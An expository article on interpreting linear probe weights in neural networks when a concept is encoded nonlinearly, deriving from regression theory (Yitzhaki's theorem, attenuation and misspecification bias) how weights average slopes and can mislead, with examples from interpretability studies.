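# What linear probe weights recover when a concept is encoded nonlinearly in a neural network's activations

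## What a linear probe's weights are and how they are read

A linear probe is a statistical model that predicts a human concept from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network. The network processes each input in layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers called its activations. Researchers fit probes to learn what information the activations carry, such as whether a sentence is true or which pieces are on a game board. Many also interpret the fitted weights as a description of how the network encodes the concept.

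In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran true and false statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta. They recorded the layer 15 activations at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. They chose that position because of an experiment in which they gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, but swapped in activations from the same sentence about Toronto. The activations near the end of the statement were among those that pushed the model's output towards "TRUE".

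Call the recorded list the activation vector, h, and one of its several thousand coordinates h_j. The concept, c, is the label: 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A linear probe for truth then computes

b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , or b + w·h for short,

where b is a constant and w, the weight vector, is the list of all the probe weights.

### Fitting a probe, and what it is fitted to

Two criteria for choosing b and w dominate in practice. Least squares minimises the average squared error,

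E[(c − b − w·h)²],

where E stands for the average over inputs. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, used it to predict where objects stand in scenes that short prompts describe. Logistic regression suits concepts with a yes-or-no answer. It passes the weighted sum through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability p, and minimises the cross-entropy,

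−E[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)], with p = σ(b + w·h),

a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes.

Both criteria depend on the conditional expectation f(h), the average value of c among the inputs that produce activation h. For a yes-or-no concept, f(h) is the share of those inputs whose answer is yes. The population of inputs must be stated, because a different mix of sentences can give a different f. The slope of f with respect to h_j is its partial derivative, the rate at which f changes as h_j changes while the other components of h stay fixed. The gradient of f is the vector of these slopes.

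For a least-squares probe, a concept is "encoded nonlinearly" if f is not a linear function of h (a constant term is allowed). For a logistic probe, it is encoded nonlinearly if the log-odds, log[f/(1 − f)], are not a linear function of h. The same concept can be nonlinear by the first definition and linear by the second. If f(h) = σ(2h₁), the log-odds are 2h₁ and a logistic probe recovers the 2 exactly, while a least-squares probe can only fit a linear function to an S-shaped curve. For a yes-or-no concept, f is a probability and must stay between 0 and 1, so it cannot be linear over an unlimited range of activations unless it is constant. Both definitions concern the average of c at a given h, which is different from the encoding direction, or how h moves when c changes.

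### Three readings of the weights

The oldest reading comes from ordinary regression, where w_j is the change in the expected value of c when h_j rises by one unit and the other activations stay fixed. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, states that this reading is right when the conditional expectation is linear.

In image classification, for example, *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) scores a hidden node's importance for a class by the absolute value of the weight connecting them, and takes a larger score to mean a larger contribution to the classification. This reading is safer than it usually is for a probe, because the linear model is the network's own classifier, so the weight is the amount by which the class score changes when the node switches from 0 to 1. A probe fitted from outside has no such guarantee,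 because the network itself may not compute the probe's weighted sum.

The weights can also be read together as a single vector. A vector of 512 weights has a direction in 512-dimensional space, and many researchers treat the direction of w as the concept's direction in that space. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, did so with OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from 20 million game transcripts. They fitted a probe for each of the 64 squares, with one weight vector for each possible state of the square (current player's piece, opponent's piece, empty), for a total of 192 vectors. The probes classified the states with 99% accuracy. The researchers then added multiples of a vector to the activations at every layer to switch a piece to the other player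 or remove it, and checked whether the predicted moves became the legal moves of the altered board. When they tuned the multiple for each test position, errors fell to nearly zero.

So adding w has an effect that fits the label. It is less clear whether w is the network's own unit of encoding, and the same experiments give a reason to doubt it. The three researchers also fitted a more structured probe, with one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a map from the activations to combinations of the two. They could reconstruct the 192 separate directions almost perfectly from this probe's parameters, and they suggest that such directions may be projections of a richer structure.

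If each weight vector is a concept's direction, the angle between two of them should reflect how the network relates the two concepts. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses these angles to map moral concepts. It takes six categories of moral judgement from Moral Foundations Theory, a theory in psychology: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, it fits a logistic probe to OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, to distinguish sentences with that moral content from matched neutral sentences. It then scales every weight vector to length one and compares each pair by cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

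A cosine near 1 would suggest a single general detector of moral content, and a cosine near 0 would suggest six unrelated detectors. The mean was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, under the same procedure. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the moral concepts are distinct in the model but share a common component. This finding depends entirely on what the weights mean. Accuracy could not have shown it, because all six moral probes reached 100% at their best layers.

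Each probe has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training examples, so many weight vectors separate the two classes without error. The logistic loss then has no minimum at any finite weights, because lengthening a separating vector always lowers it. The resulting vector therefore depends on the training method and on when training stops. Reblitz-Richardson refitted the probes on resampled data and got similar vectors in the middle and late layers, with cosines to the originals of about 0.8 or more. This reduces the concern about sampling noise, but it shows only that the fitting procedure gives consistent results.

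A more informative check in the study replaces each weight vector with the difference between the average moral and average neutral activations. Tehenan and colleagues treat these two vectors as roughly interchangeable, but in this study the cosine between them was only 0.67 to 0.72. With the replacement, the mean cosine between moral concepts at the first layer stayed positive but rose from 0.22 to 0.41, so the concepts look nearly twice as related by this measure.

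### The hypothesis behind the readings

Reading weights as directions is natural under the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their inputs as directions in activation space. The strong form, that all features are directions, has well-documented counterexamples. Those listed by Lee, Canby and colleagues in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) include circular codes for days of the week and spiral codes for numbers. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported but nearly impossible to refute, so the survey proposes testing the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

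Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) give a partial account of how a linear code might arise, at least for truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the text that followed.

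### What least squares returns when f is not linear

None of this stops anyone from fitting a linear probe to a nonlinear encoding. The fit always returns something, and a short calculation shows what. Write c = f(h) + e, where e is the part of c that the activations leave undetermined. At every h the average of e is zero, so e is uncorrelated with anything computed from h, and the squared error splits in two:

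E[(c − b − w·h)²] = E[e²] + E[(f(h) − b − w·h)²].

The first term is the same whatever the weights. Least squares therefore minimises the second, and the fitted probe is the best linear approximation to f, best in the sense of average squared distance over the population. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, take this as the definition of what regression coefficients are when nobody assumes that the linear model is true. The solution is

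w = Var(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, f(h)),

with Var(h) the covariance matrix of the activations. It requires finite variances and no activation that is an exact linear combination of the others, but nothing about the shape of f.

A similar argument applies to logistic probes. Averaging the cross-entropy over all inputs with the same h replaces c with f(h), so the fitted curve is the logistic function closest to f in cross-entropy. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the approximation view to almost any type of regression.

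Both criteria compare the values of the fitted function and f, not their derivatives, and two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, suppose a single activation h has a standard normal distribution and f(h) = h + 0.05 sin(100h). The best line has a slope of almost exactly 1 and never misses f by more than about 0.05. But the slope of f is 1 + 5 cos(100h), which oscillates between −4 and 6 and is rarely close to 1. Newey (2007), in the lecture notes *Nonparametric Regression*, warns that in general the least-squares coefficient is not even a weighted average of the derivative of f, although with a single activation it is one. Buja and colleagues report general agreement that, under nonlinearity, a coefficient can no longer be read in the oldest way, as the average difference in the outcome for a unit difference in one variable at fixed levels of the others.

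Suppose c = h₁², where h₁ is distributed symmetrically around zero. Then h₁ completely determines c, but the probe's weight on h₁ is zero. The weight is proportional to the covariance of h₁ and h₁², which is E[h₁³] − E[h₁]E[h₁²], and both terms are zero by symmetry. The probe therefore predicts the mean of c for every input. The slope of c with respect to h₁ is 2h₁, which is zero only at h₁ = 0, but the negative slopes on the left cancel the positive slopes on the right.

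A logistic probe does no better on the binary version of the concept, where c = 1 when h₁ is more than one unit from zero. Flipping the sign of h₁ leaves the data unchanged, so w₁ and −w₁ fit equally well. Since the loss has a single minimum, w₁ must be zero.

### How well a probe predicts, and what its weights mean

A linear probe can predict a concept well even when its weight is a poor measure of how the concept changes with the activation. In the parabola example, the probe predicted poorly and its weight of zero was uninformative. If c is still h₁² but h₁ is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the weight becomes 6 and the probe accounts for 36/38 of the variance of c, or about 95%. That is an excellent fit by the usual standards of probing, but 6 is the correct effect of a small increase in h₁ only near the mean. Across the range that holds about 95% of the inputs, the slope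 of f runs from 2 to 10.

The reverse happens as well. Suppose c = 2h₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, and h₁ has a standard deviation of 1. The probe accounts for about 1% of the variance, and a researcher who looked only at its predictive power would discard it. Its weight in the population is exactly 2, which is the slope of f everywhere. (Estimating that 2 from a finite sample would take a good deal of data.)

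How well a probe predicts is therefore a separate question from what its weights mean. The survey's criterion for a linear representation concerns prediction, since it tests whether some weighted sum of the activations predicts the feature to within a stated error. The 99% accuracy on Othello boards also measures prediction. High accuracy does not establish that the network relies on the concept, either. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on auditing networks for shortcuts, cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered, with high accuracy, concepts that were irrelevant to the network's task.

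## One activation: the weight as an average of slopes

When a probe reads a single activation, its weight is exactly an average of the slopes of f, whatever the shape of f. The distribution of the activation alone determines how much each slope counts. This result comes from economics. Yitzhaki (1996), in *On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics*, worried that regressions on income depend heavily on the slopes among high-income groups, which may be undesirable in welfare analysis. Work on probes does not seem to have used the result, so the applications to activations below are derivations from it, not published findings.

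Researchers fit probes this small in practice. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) uses them to study individual neurons in language models, including one that activates on the keyword "return" if and only if the code is in Go. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests learned features with probes that use only the one or five most discriminative features for each of 113 yes-or-no tasks.

### The theorem and its proof

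Call the activation T, its mean μ and its density p(t), and let f(t) be the average of c among inputs with T = t. With one activation, the least-squares weight is w = Cov(c, T)/Var(T). Yitzhaki's theorem states that

w = ∫ f′(t) ω(t) dt, where ω(t) = E[T − μ | T > t] · P(T > t) / Var(T).

The values ω(t) are the weights used to average the slopes. Each ω(t) is the share of inputs whose activation exceeds t, multiplied by how far their mean activation lies above the overall mean, and divided by the variance of the activation.

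Heckman (2023), in *IV Weights and Yitzhaki's Theorem*, gives a proof by integration by parts. Only the covariance needs any work. Averaging c among inputs with the same activation turns it into f(T), so

Cov(c, T) = E[c(T − μ)] = E[f(T)(T − μ)] = ∫ f(t)(t − μ)p(t) dt.

Now let G(t) be the integral of (u − μ)p(u) over all u from t upwards. Raising t removes a sliver from the bottom of that range, so G′(t) = −(t − μ)p(t), and the covariance equals −∫ f(t)G′(t) dt. Integration by parts moves the derivative from G to f:

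−∫ f(t)G′(t) dt = −[f(t)G(t)] + ∫ f′(t)G(t) dt,

where the square bracket stands for the value at t = ∞ minus the value at t = −∞. G is zero at both ends. At the top no inputs remain, and at the bottom G is the average of T − μ over everyone, which is zero by the definition of μ. If f is a probability, it is bounded and the bracket vanishes. (If f can grow without limit, it must grow slowly enough for the product to vanish too.) That leaves

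Cov(c, T) = ∫ f′(t)G(t) dt.

G(t) is the average of T − μ over inputs with T above t, multiplied by those inputs' share of the population, so dividing by Var(T) gives the theorem.

Yitzhaki's paper did not state the conditions f must satisfy, and several later proofs assumed that T has a bounded range, which excludes the normal distribution. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2025) removed that restriction in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*. Their version allows f to have kinks but not jumps, and otherwise requires little more than that the quantities in the formula exist.

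The theorem also has a finite-sample version that needs no calculus. Heckman (2023), in *Theil Interpretation of Regression*, starts from a 1950 formula in which the least-squares slope is an average of the slopes between every pair of data points, weighted by the squared distance between their activations. Sorting the points by activation and collecting terms turns this into a weighted average of the slopes between neighbours alone. Suppose three inputs have activations 0, 1 and 3 and concept values 0, 1 and 1. The neighbouring slopes are 1 and 0, with weights 2/7 and 5/7, so the fitted slope is 2/7. The second slope gets more weight mostly because it spans a gap twice as long.

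### Which slopes count most

The slope-averaging weights are never negative. For t above the mean, this is because every input above t has T − μ > 0. For t below the mean, every input below t has T − μ < 0. Since T − μ averages to zero over all inputs, its average over the inputs above t must be positive. The weights also sum to one. Heckman and Pinto (2022), in *Revised Yitzhaki*, check this with a straight line. Its slope is the same everywhere, and the regression must return that slope, which it does only if the weights sum to one.

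Since G′(t) = −(t − μ)p(t), G rises until t reaches the mean and then falls, and it goes to zero at both extremes. The formula for ω doesn't depend on the concept, so two probes for different concepts on the same activation and the same inputs use the same ω to average their slopes.

Kunievsky proves that, for a given distribution of the regressors, essentially only one set of slope-averaging weights reproduces the coefficient for every possible f.

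For a normal activation with variance σ², G(t) = σ²p(t), because both sides have the derivative −(t − μ)p(t). Hence ω(t) = p(t), and w = E[f′(T)], the plain average of the slope over the inputs. Statisticians call this case Stein's lemma. *Normality Is a Necessary and Sufficient Condition for OLS* (Preminger and Shalit, 2002) shows that no other distribution has this property. Setting ω equal to p gives σ²p′(t) = −(t − μ)p(t), and the normal density is the only solution.

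They also write that with any other distribution, regression attributes most of the weight to the more extreme observations. That is too strong, as an activation spread evenly between −1 and 1 shows. Its density is 1/2 and its variance 1/3, and G(t) = (1 − t²)/4, so

ω(t) = (3/4)(1 − t²).

*On the Interpretation of the Intergenerational Elasticity and the Rank-Rank Coefficients* (Kunievsky, 2024) gives the equivalent formula, 6t(1 − t), for a uniform variable on [0, 1]. Near the ends of the range, ω falls well below the density, so extreme inputs get less weight than their frequency alone would give them.

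Now let the concept be c = T³. Its slope is 3t², which is zero in the middle and 3 at the ends. The probe weight is

w = ∫ 3t² · (3/4)(1 − t²) dt = (9/4)(2/3 − 2/5) = 0.6,

while the plain average slope is 3E[T²] = 1. The regression understates the average by 40% because the steep slopes lie where ω is small.

Other distributions push the error the other way. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the normal. For a Laplace activation centred on zero whose density falls off as e^(−|t|/s), the ratio of ω(t) to p(t) works out as (1 + |t|/s)/2. Inputs at the centre count for half their share and inputs at |t| = 5s for three times theirs. The 5% of inputs beyond 3s in either direction carry 12% of the slope-averaging weight. For c = T³ the probe weight is E[T⁴]/E[T²] whenever T is symmetric around zero, which makes the comparison easy:

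| Distribution of T (mean 0, variance 1/3) | Average slope of T³ | Probe weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 0.6 |
| Normal | 1 | 1 |
| Laplace | 1 | 2 |

Across the rows, the concept depends on the activation in the same way and the activation has the same mean and variance, but the probe weight varies by a factor of more than three.

### Are real activations normal?

Only some of a language model's activations look normally distributed. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the values entering the attention and MLP blocks (the two kinds of processing step that alternate through the network) look normal, while the intermediate values inside the blocks look Laplacian. *Expected Attention* (2025) also finds that the values entering the MLP blocks are mostly single-peaked and roughly normal, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. The "average slope"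 reading is therefore more plausible for a probe on the inputs to a block than for a probe on the values inside one.

Closer to the probing case, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined single neurons in Llama-3.2-3B one concept at a time, for instance only on news stories about sport. Across five datasets, the average skewness was close to 0 and the average kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 0 and 3 for a normal distribution. Nearly all neurons also passed a goodness-of-fit test that allows a gap of up to 0.1 between the observed and normal cumulative distributions, but this test is too lenient to support the average-slope reading. The uniform and Laplace distributions would also pass, since each stays within about 0.06 of a normal with the same mean and variance, yet their probe weights in the table are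 0.6 and 2. The kurtosis figures are more useful. For a symmetric activation with a kurtosis of 4, the probe weight on T³ would be a third larger than the average slope.

A bigger obstacle is that a probe trains on inputs with and without the concept together, while Haider and colleagues measured each concept separately. They found that for the neurons most responsive to a concept, different concepts produce normal-looking distributions with different means and limited overlap. Pooling two such distributions does not produce a normal distribution, and the better the neuron separates the concepts, the further the result is from normal.

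### A concept that switches on at a threshold

Suppose that c = 1 when T exceeds some value a, and c = 0 otherwise. Then f jumps at a and has zero slope everywhere else, so the integral formula does not apply as it stands. But we can compute the covariance directly as the average of T − μ over the inputs with T > a, times the share of such inputs, G(a). The probe weight is therefore ω(a), the slope-averaging weight at the threshold.

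For a standard normal activation, the weight is the normal density at the threshold a, which is 0.40 for a threshold at 0 and 0.05 for a threshold at 2. The activation completely determines the concept in both cases, so the sevenfold difference in the weights comes only from how far the threshold lies from the mean.

The probe's predictions also get worse, and the share of the variance of c that they explain drops from 64% to 13%. With the threshold at 2, the fitted line is about 0.023 + 0.054T, which does not reach 0.5 until T is nearly 9. A researcher who counted predictions above 0.5 as "yes" would almost never get a "yes", although the right cutoff on the same line would classify every input correctly.

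A logistic probe on the same data can separate the classes perfectly, like the moral probes described earlier, so its weight has no finite optimum unless the fit penalises large weights. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes this condition explicit. A perfectly encoded concept can therefore get a weight of 0.05 under one fitting criterion and an unbounded weight under the other.

The threshold case also makes the theorem more intuitive. Any smooth f is a sum of tiny steps, with a step of height f′(t)dt at each t. Least squares is linear in the labels, so the weight for f is the sum of the weights for the steps, and each step contributes its height times ω(t).

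It also gives a way to measure ω. To find ω(t), we label each input 1 if its activation is at least t and 0 otherwise, then fit a least-squares line to those labels. The line's slope is ω(t). Repeating this for many values of t traces the whole curve and requires no concept labels. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller recommend that economists always plot it. When they did so for four published series of government-spending shocks, two of the curves put heavy weight on large positive shocks because of one extreme observation in the third quarter of 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Regressions on those two series mostly measure the effect of sudden military build-ups.

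Real models contain concepts that appear only at high activations. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token (a piece of an image or text) for a concept by taking the dot product of its activation vector with a concept vector. On the OpenSurfaces image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the 98th percentile of other tokens. The rest were hard to distinguish from tokens outside the concept. Yet most images containing the concept had at least one token above that threshold, and detecting concepts from the highest scores alone beat competing methods by up to 14 points of F1, a measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses.

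Goldberg and colleagues do not report f for these scores. But if the concept's probability is nearly flat for most scores and climbs in the tail, the least-squares weight is an average of slopes dominated by the flat part. The weight would then be small even though scores in the tail are reliable evidence of the concept.

### Two clusters with nothing between them

Suppose half the inputs have activations between −1.1 and −0.9, and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1, spread evenly within each range. No input falls in the gap between the ranges, so p(t) = 0 there and G stays at its maximum. The gap holds 90% of the slope-averaging weight, and the two clusters, which contain all of the data, hold the other 10%.

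The data don't determine the slope of f where there are no inputs, so Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller fill such gaps with a straight line between the nearest observed values. This choice does not affect the coefficient, because ω is constant across the gap and only the total rise matters, but it does affect the interpretation. If c is 0 throughout the left cluster and 1 throughout the right, the probe weight is 0.50, and all of it comes from the interpolated line. The data would be the same whether the concept switched on at −0.5, switched on at 0.7, or rose steadily. In effect, the weight is the difference between the two group averages divided by the distance between the groups.

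The probe weight can even have the opposite sign from the slope of f at every input. If the activations stay the same but f falls from 0.4 to 0.2 across the left cluster and from 0.8 to 0.6 across the right, the slope is −1 at every activation that occurs. The probe weight is still +0.20, because f rises from 0.2 to 0.8 across the gap between the clusters.

The same happens in a less tidy example. If each cluster is normal with standard deviation 1 and their means are 6 apart, only 2.3% of inputs lie within one unit of the midpoint, but that range has 30% of the slope-averaging weight. Outliers can also create a gap. If 999 of every 1,000 inputs come from a standard normal distribution and the other has an activation of 50, about two thirds of the slope-averaging weight falls between 4 and 50, where there are almost no inputs.

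The evidence on how often neurons look like this is so far indirect. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to particular languages. For each neuron, it splits the languages into two groups whose activation distributions overlap as little as possible, and treats the smaller group as the neuron's candidate languages. The method does not assume two clear peaks, and it can also pick out neurons with three or more separated groups. But it is best suited to neurons where one group of languages is far from the rest, and for those neurons a probe weight would mostly describe the space between the groups.

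### What the weight still shows

If f never falls as T rises, the probe weight cannot be negative, however curved f is. The weight also always lies within the range of the slopes it averages. Those slopes include the ones across gaps in the data, so the falling clusters above do not contradict either result. But a positive weight does not show that f rises everywhere, and a concept that occupies a middle band of activations can produce a weight of either sign.

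Adding a squared term to the probe to capture curvature can remove the guarantee. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that for a standard normal T, the slope of the fitted quadratic at t is E[f′(T)] + t·E[f″(T)], where f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. For f(t) = −e^(−t), which rises everywhere, this equals 1.65(1 − t). The fitted slope is therefore negative whenever T is above 1, which is about 16% of inputs. A straight line fitted to the same data has a slope of 1.65, the correct average.

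The size of the weight is much less informative than its sign. An activation that completely determines the concept may have a weight of only 0.05. Ranking activations by the size of their weights is riskier still, because each activation has its own ω. Standardising the activations to equal variance removes differences in units but doesn't solve this problem, since the three distributions in the table already had equal variance. Kunievsky raises the same problem for income mobility. Two countries may have the same relation between parents' and children's incomes but different regression coefficients, because parents' incomes are spread differently. Comparing two concepts on one activation is safer, as long as both probes use the same inputs, because a different mix of inputs changes ω.

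The weight need not match the slope of f at any given input. In the cubic example, the slope ranges from 0 to 3 and equals the weight, 0.6, at only two activations, about 0.45 on either side of zero. In the threshold example with a at 0, the weight is 0.40, and f does not have that slope at any input.

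## Several activations: attenuation and bias in a single weight

The guarantees for a probe on a single activation fail when the probe uses several, and most probes use thousands. For example, let x have a standard normal distribution, and let the two activations be h₁ = x² plus independent noise with variance 1, and h₂ = x. Let the concept be c = h₁ − 3h₂². Whenever h₁ rises by 1 and h₂ stays fixed, c rises by exactly 1, but a least-squares probe on both activations gives h₁ a weight of −1.

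Kunievsky explains such numbers by splitting a regression coefficient into a bias and an average of slopes that is shrunk towards zero. As with Yitzhaki's theorem, the applications to probes below are derivations, not published findings.

### What is left of an activation after linear prediction

Pick one activation h_j and write r for the list of all the others. Let L(r) be the best linear prediction of h_j from r, and let u = h_j − L(r) be the remainder. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the probe weight on h_j is the slope from regressing c on u alone:

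w_j = Cov(c, u) / Var(u).

The probe's errors, c − b − w·h, are uncorrelated with every activation, and therefore with u, which is a linear combination of activations. So Cov(c, u) = Cov(w·h, u). Since u is uncorrelated with every activation in r, Cov(w·h, u) = w_j·Cov(h_j, u) = w_j·Var(u).

If u contained only the variation in h_j that is separate from the other activations, w_j would be easy to interpret. But L(r) removes only what a weighted sum can predict. Let m(r) be the average of h_j among inputs that share the same r. The linearity gap is the difference between this true average and the linear prediction, Δ(r) = m(r) − L(r), and the remainder splits into

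u = [h_j − m(r)] + Δ(r).

The bracketed term is how far h_j lies from its average among inputs with the same values of the other activations. Δ(r) is a nonlinear function of those other activations alone, so it reflects no separate variation in h_j. It stays in u because a linear prediction cannot capture it.

In the opening example, x² and x are uncorrelated, so the best linear prediction of h₁ from h₂ is the constant 1. The true average of h₁ given h₂ is h₂². The bracket is therefore the noise, with variance 1, and Δ = h₂² − 1, with variance 2. The probe's weight on h₁ depends on the variation in h₁ that remains after subtracting the linear prediction, and two thirds of that variation comes from h₂.

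### The decomposition and its proof

The bracket averages to zero at every r, so it is uncorrelated with Δ(r), and the variance of u is the sum of two parts:

Var(u) = V + Var(Δ), where V = E[Var(h_j | r)].

The covariance splits in the same way, into Cov(c, h_j − m(r)) + Cov(c, Δ). Slopes come in only through Cov(c, h_j − m(r)), and the argument is Yitzhaki's, repeated at each value of r. Hold r fixed and let

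G(t, r) = E[h_j − m(r) | h_j > t, r] · P(h_j > t | r).

Integration by parts turns the covariance at that r into the integral over t of G(t, r) times the slope of f with respect to h_j. Averaging this integral over r gives the covariance in the whole population.

At each r, G is non-negative and its integral over t is Var(h_j | r). Dividing by V therefore gives slope-averaging weights that sum to one over all t and r together. Call the resulting average slope S. Then

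w_j = S · V/(V + Var Δ) + Cov(c, Δ)/(V + Var Δ).

G has to use the conditional mean m(r), as Kunievsky's proposition and proof do. The paper's displayed definition of the average uses the overall mean of h_j instead. Under that definition, some slopes could get a negative share, and the shares would not sum to one.

A corollary in the same paper leads to a form that is easier to think with. Let λ = V/(V + Var Δ), and let B be the slope from regressing c on Δ alone. Then

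w_j = λS + (1 − λ)B.

The probe weight is a weighted average of two slopes, S and B. S measures how c changes with h_j when the other activations are held fixed, and B measures how c changes when the other activations move h_j along the curve that the linear prediction missed. The weighting, λ, depends only on the activations, so it is the same for every concept.

### Attenuation

If c is uncorrelated with Δ, the bias term disappears and the weight is λS, which is smaller than S whenever the linearity gap varies. Kunievsky compares this attenuation to the effect of measurement error in ordinary regression, where noise in a variable pulls its coefficient towards zero.

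The concept c = h₁ − h₂² shows why the comparison fits. This c is exactly the noise in h₁, and its slope with respect to h₁ is 1. Recovering c requires subtracting h₂² from h₁, which a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ cannot do. For the linear probe, h₁ is c plus the unrelated term h₂², so least squares shrinks the weight on h₁ from 1 to 1/3.

The amount of shrinkage depends on the ratio of Var(Δ) to V, so a small gap can matter a great deal. Suppose h_j has variance 1 and the other activations predict it so well that V is 0.01. A gap with a variance of 0.01, or 1% of the variance of h_j, then cuts the contribution of the slopes in half. An April 2024 draft by Kunievsky makes the general point that attenuation tends to grow as the other regressors explain more of the variable of interest. A probe on a language model has thousands of other regressors, so V could easily be small. (If they determine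 h_j completely, V is zero and h_j has no separate variation over which to average slopes, as happens with some curved encodings.)

### Misspecification bias

The other term, Cov(c, Δ)/(V + Var Δ), contains no slope with respect to h_j. It is non-zero whenever the concept covaries with the curved function of the other activations that the linear prediction left in u. Kunievsky likens it to omitted-variable bias. The probe has no term for that function, so the function's covariance with the concept is attributed to h_j.

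The two activations from the opening example are enough to produce very different mixtures of attenuation and bias:

| Concept | Slope with respect to h₁ | Shrunk slope | Misspecification bias | Probe weight on h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| h₁ − h₂² | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| h₁ − 3h₂² | 1 | 1/3 | −4/3 | −1 |
| h₂² | 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Three of these concepts have a slope of 1 everywhere, but their weights are 1, 1/3 and −1. A concept that never falls as the activation rises cannot have a negative weight when there is only one activation, but it can when there are two, because the bias can then have either sign and any size. Replacing −3 with −30 in the third concept would change its weight to −19 and leave its slope at 1.

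### A concept and its noisy copy

The last row of the table is the most relevant to probing. The concept is c = x², which h₂ determines completely. Once h₂ is known, h₁ adds only noise, so the slope of f with respect to h₁ is zero at every input. The best linear probe is 1/3 + (2/3)h₁, which gives h₂ a weight of zero and accounts for 2/3 of the variance of c. Since the slope of f with respect to h₁ is zero, the entire weight of 2/3 on h₁ is misspecification bias.

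The weight on h₂ is zero for a different reason. For any value of h₁, positive and negative values of x are equally likely, so the average of h₂ given h₁ is always zero and h₂ has no linearity gap. Its weight is therefore a true average of slopes, which cancel as they did for the parabola with one activation. Ranking the two activations by weight would put h₂ last, even though it determines the concept.

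The weight of 2/3 is biased only as an estimate of how the expected value of c changes with h₁ while h₂ stays fixed. Linear probes are often used just to find a copy of the concept that a weighted sum can read, and h₁ does hold one. For that purpose 2/3 is the right weight, because no other weighted sum of the two activations predicts c better.

Dropping h₂ from the probe leaves the weight on h₁ at 2/3, because h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated. But with only one activation in the probe, Yitzhaki's theorem applies, so there is no bias term. The weight is now a true average of the slopes of one curve, the mean of c at each value of h₁. Whether the weight includes a bias term therefore depends on which activations the probe holds fixed. The researcher's question determines whether h₂ should be one of them.

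Neither interpretation shows that the network uses h₁. A later layer might read the concept from h₁ and ignore h₂. Changing h₁ would then change the output even though the slope of f is zero. Or the layer might use h₂ and ignore h₁. A probe is fit only to how the activations and the concept vary together, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether probe directions matter to the network. They fitted probes for the birth years of named people to layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. For pairs of people, they then replaced one person's component along the probe's direction with the other's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved towards the other person's. With the least-squares probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no replacement at all. A ridge probe, which adds a penalty on large weights, brought the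 error down to 7.1. (They chose the strength of the penalty by this same test, which flatters the ridge probe somewhat.)

The least-squares probe still had the lowest prediction error on its training data, 0.067 for a target with variance 1. Overfitting explains part of this low error, since least squares with 4,096 coordinates and 8,000 people would account for about half the variance of pure noise. But the researchers found the same pattern in a small transformer for which they could list every input sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling error cannot be the whole explanation.

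They diagnose a fault separate from the linearity gap. The least-squares weight along each principal direction of the activations is the covariance with the target divided by the variance in that direction. A direction with almost no variance can get a very large weight even if its covariance with the target is small. This can happen even when the activations are linearly related to one another and Δ is zero. The two faults can also compound, because Var(u) is the denominator of both terms in Kunievsky's formula, so a small Var(u) magnifies any covariance.

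### When the weight equals the average slope

If the average of h_j given the other activations is a linear function of them, Δ is zero everywhere. There is then no attenuation or bias, and w_j = S, however curved f is. Kunievsky gives two cases in which the average is linear. In the first, the other regressors are discrete and the regression has a separate indicator for every combination of their values. In the second, the joint distribution is elliptical, meaning that its density is constant on ellipsoids around a centre, as with the multivariate normal.

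Checking activations one at a time cannot establish that their joint distribution is elliptical. For example, let h₂ be standard normal, and let h₁ equal h₂ when h₂ is between −1 and 1 and −h₂ otherwise. Both activations are exactly normal, but plotting one against the other gives a zigzag, so their joint distribution is not elliptical. The nearly normal neurons that Haider and colleagues measured could be related to one another in similarly nonlinear ways.

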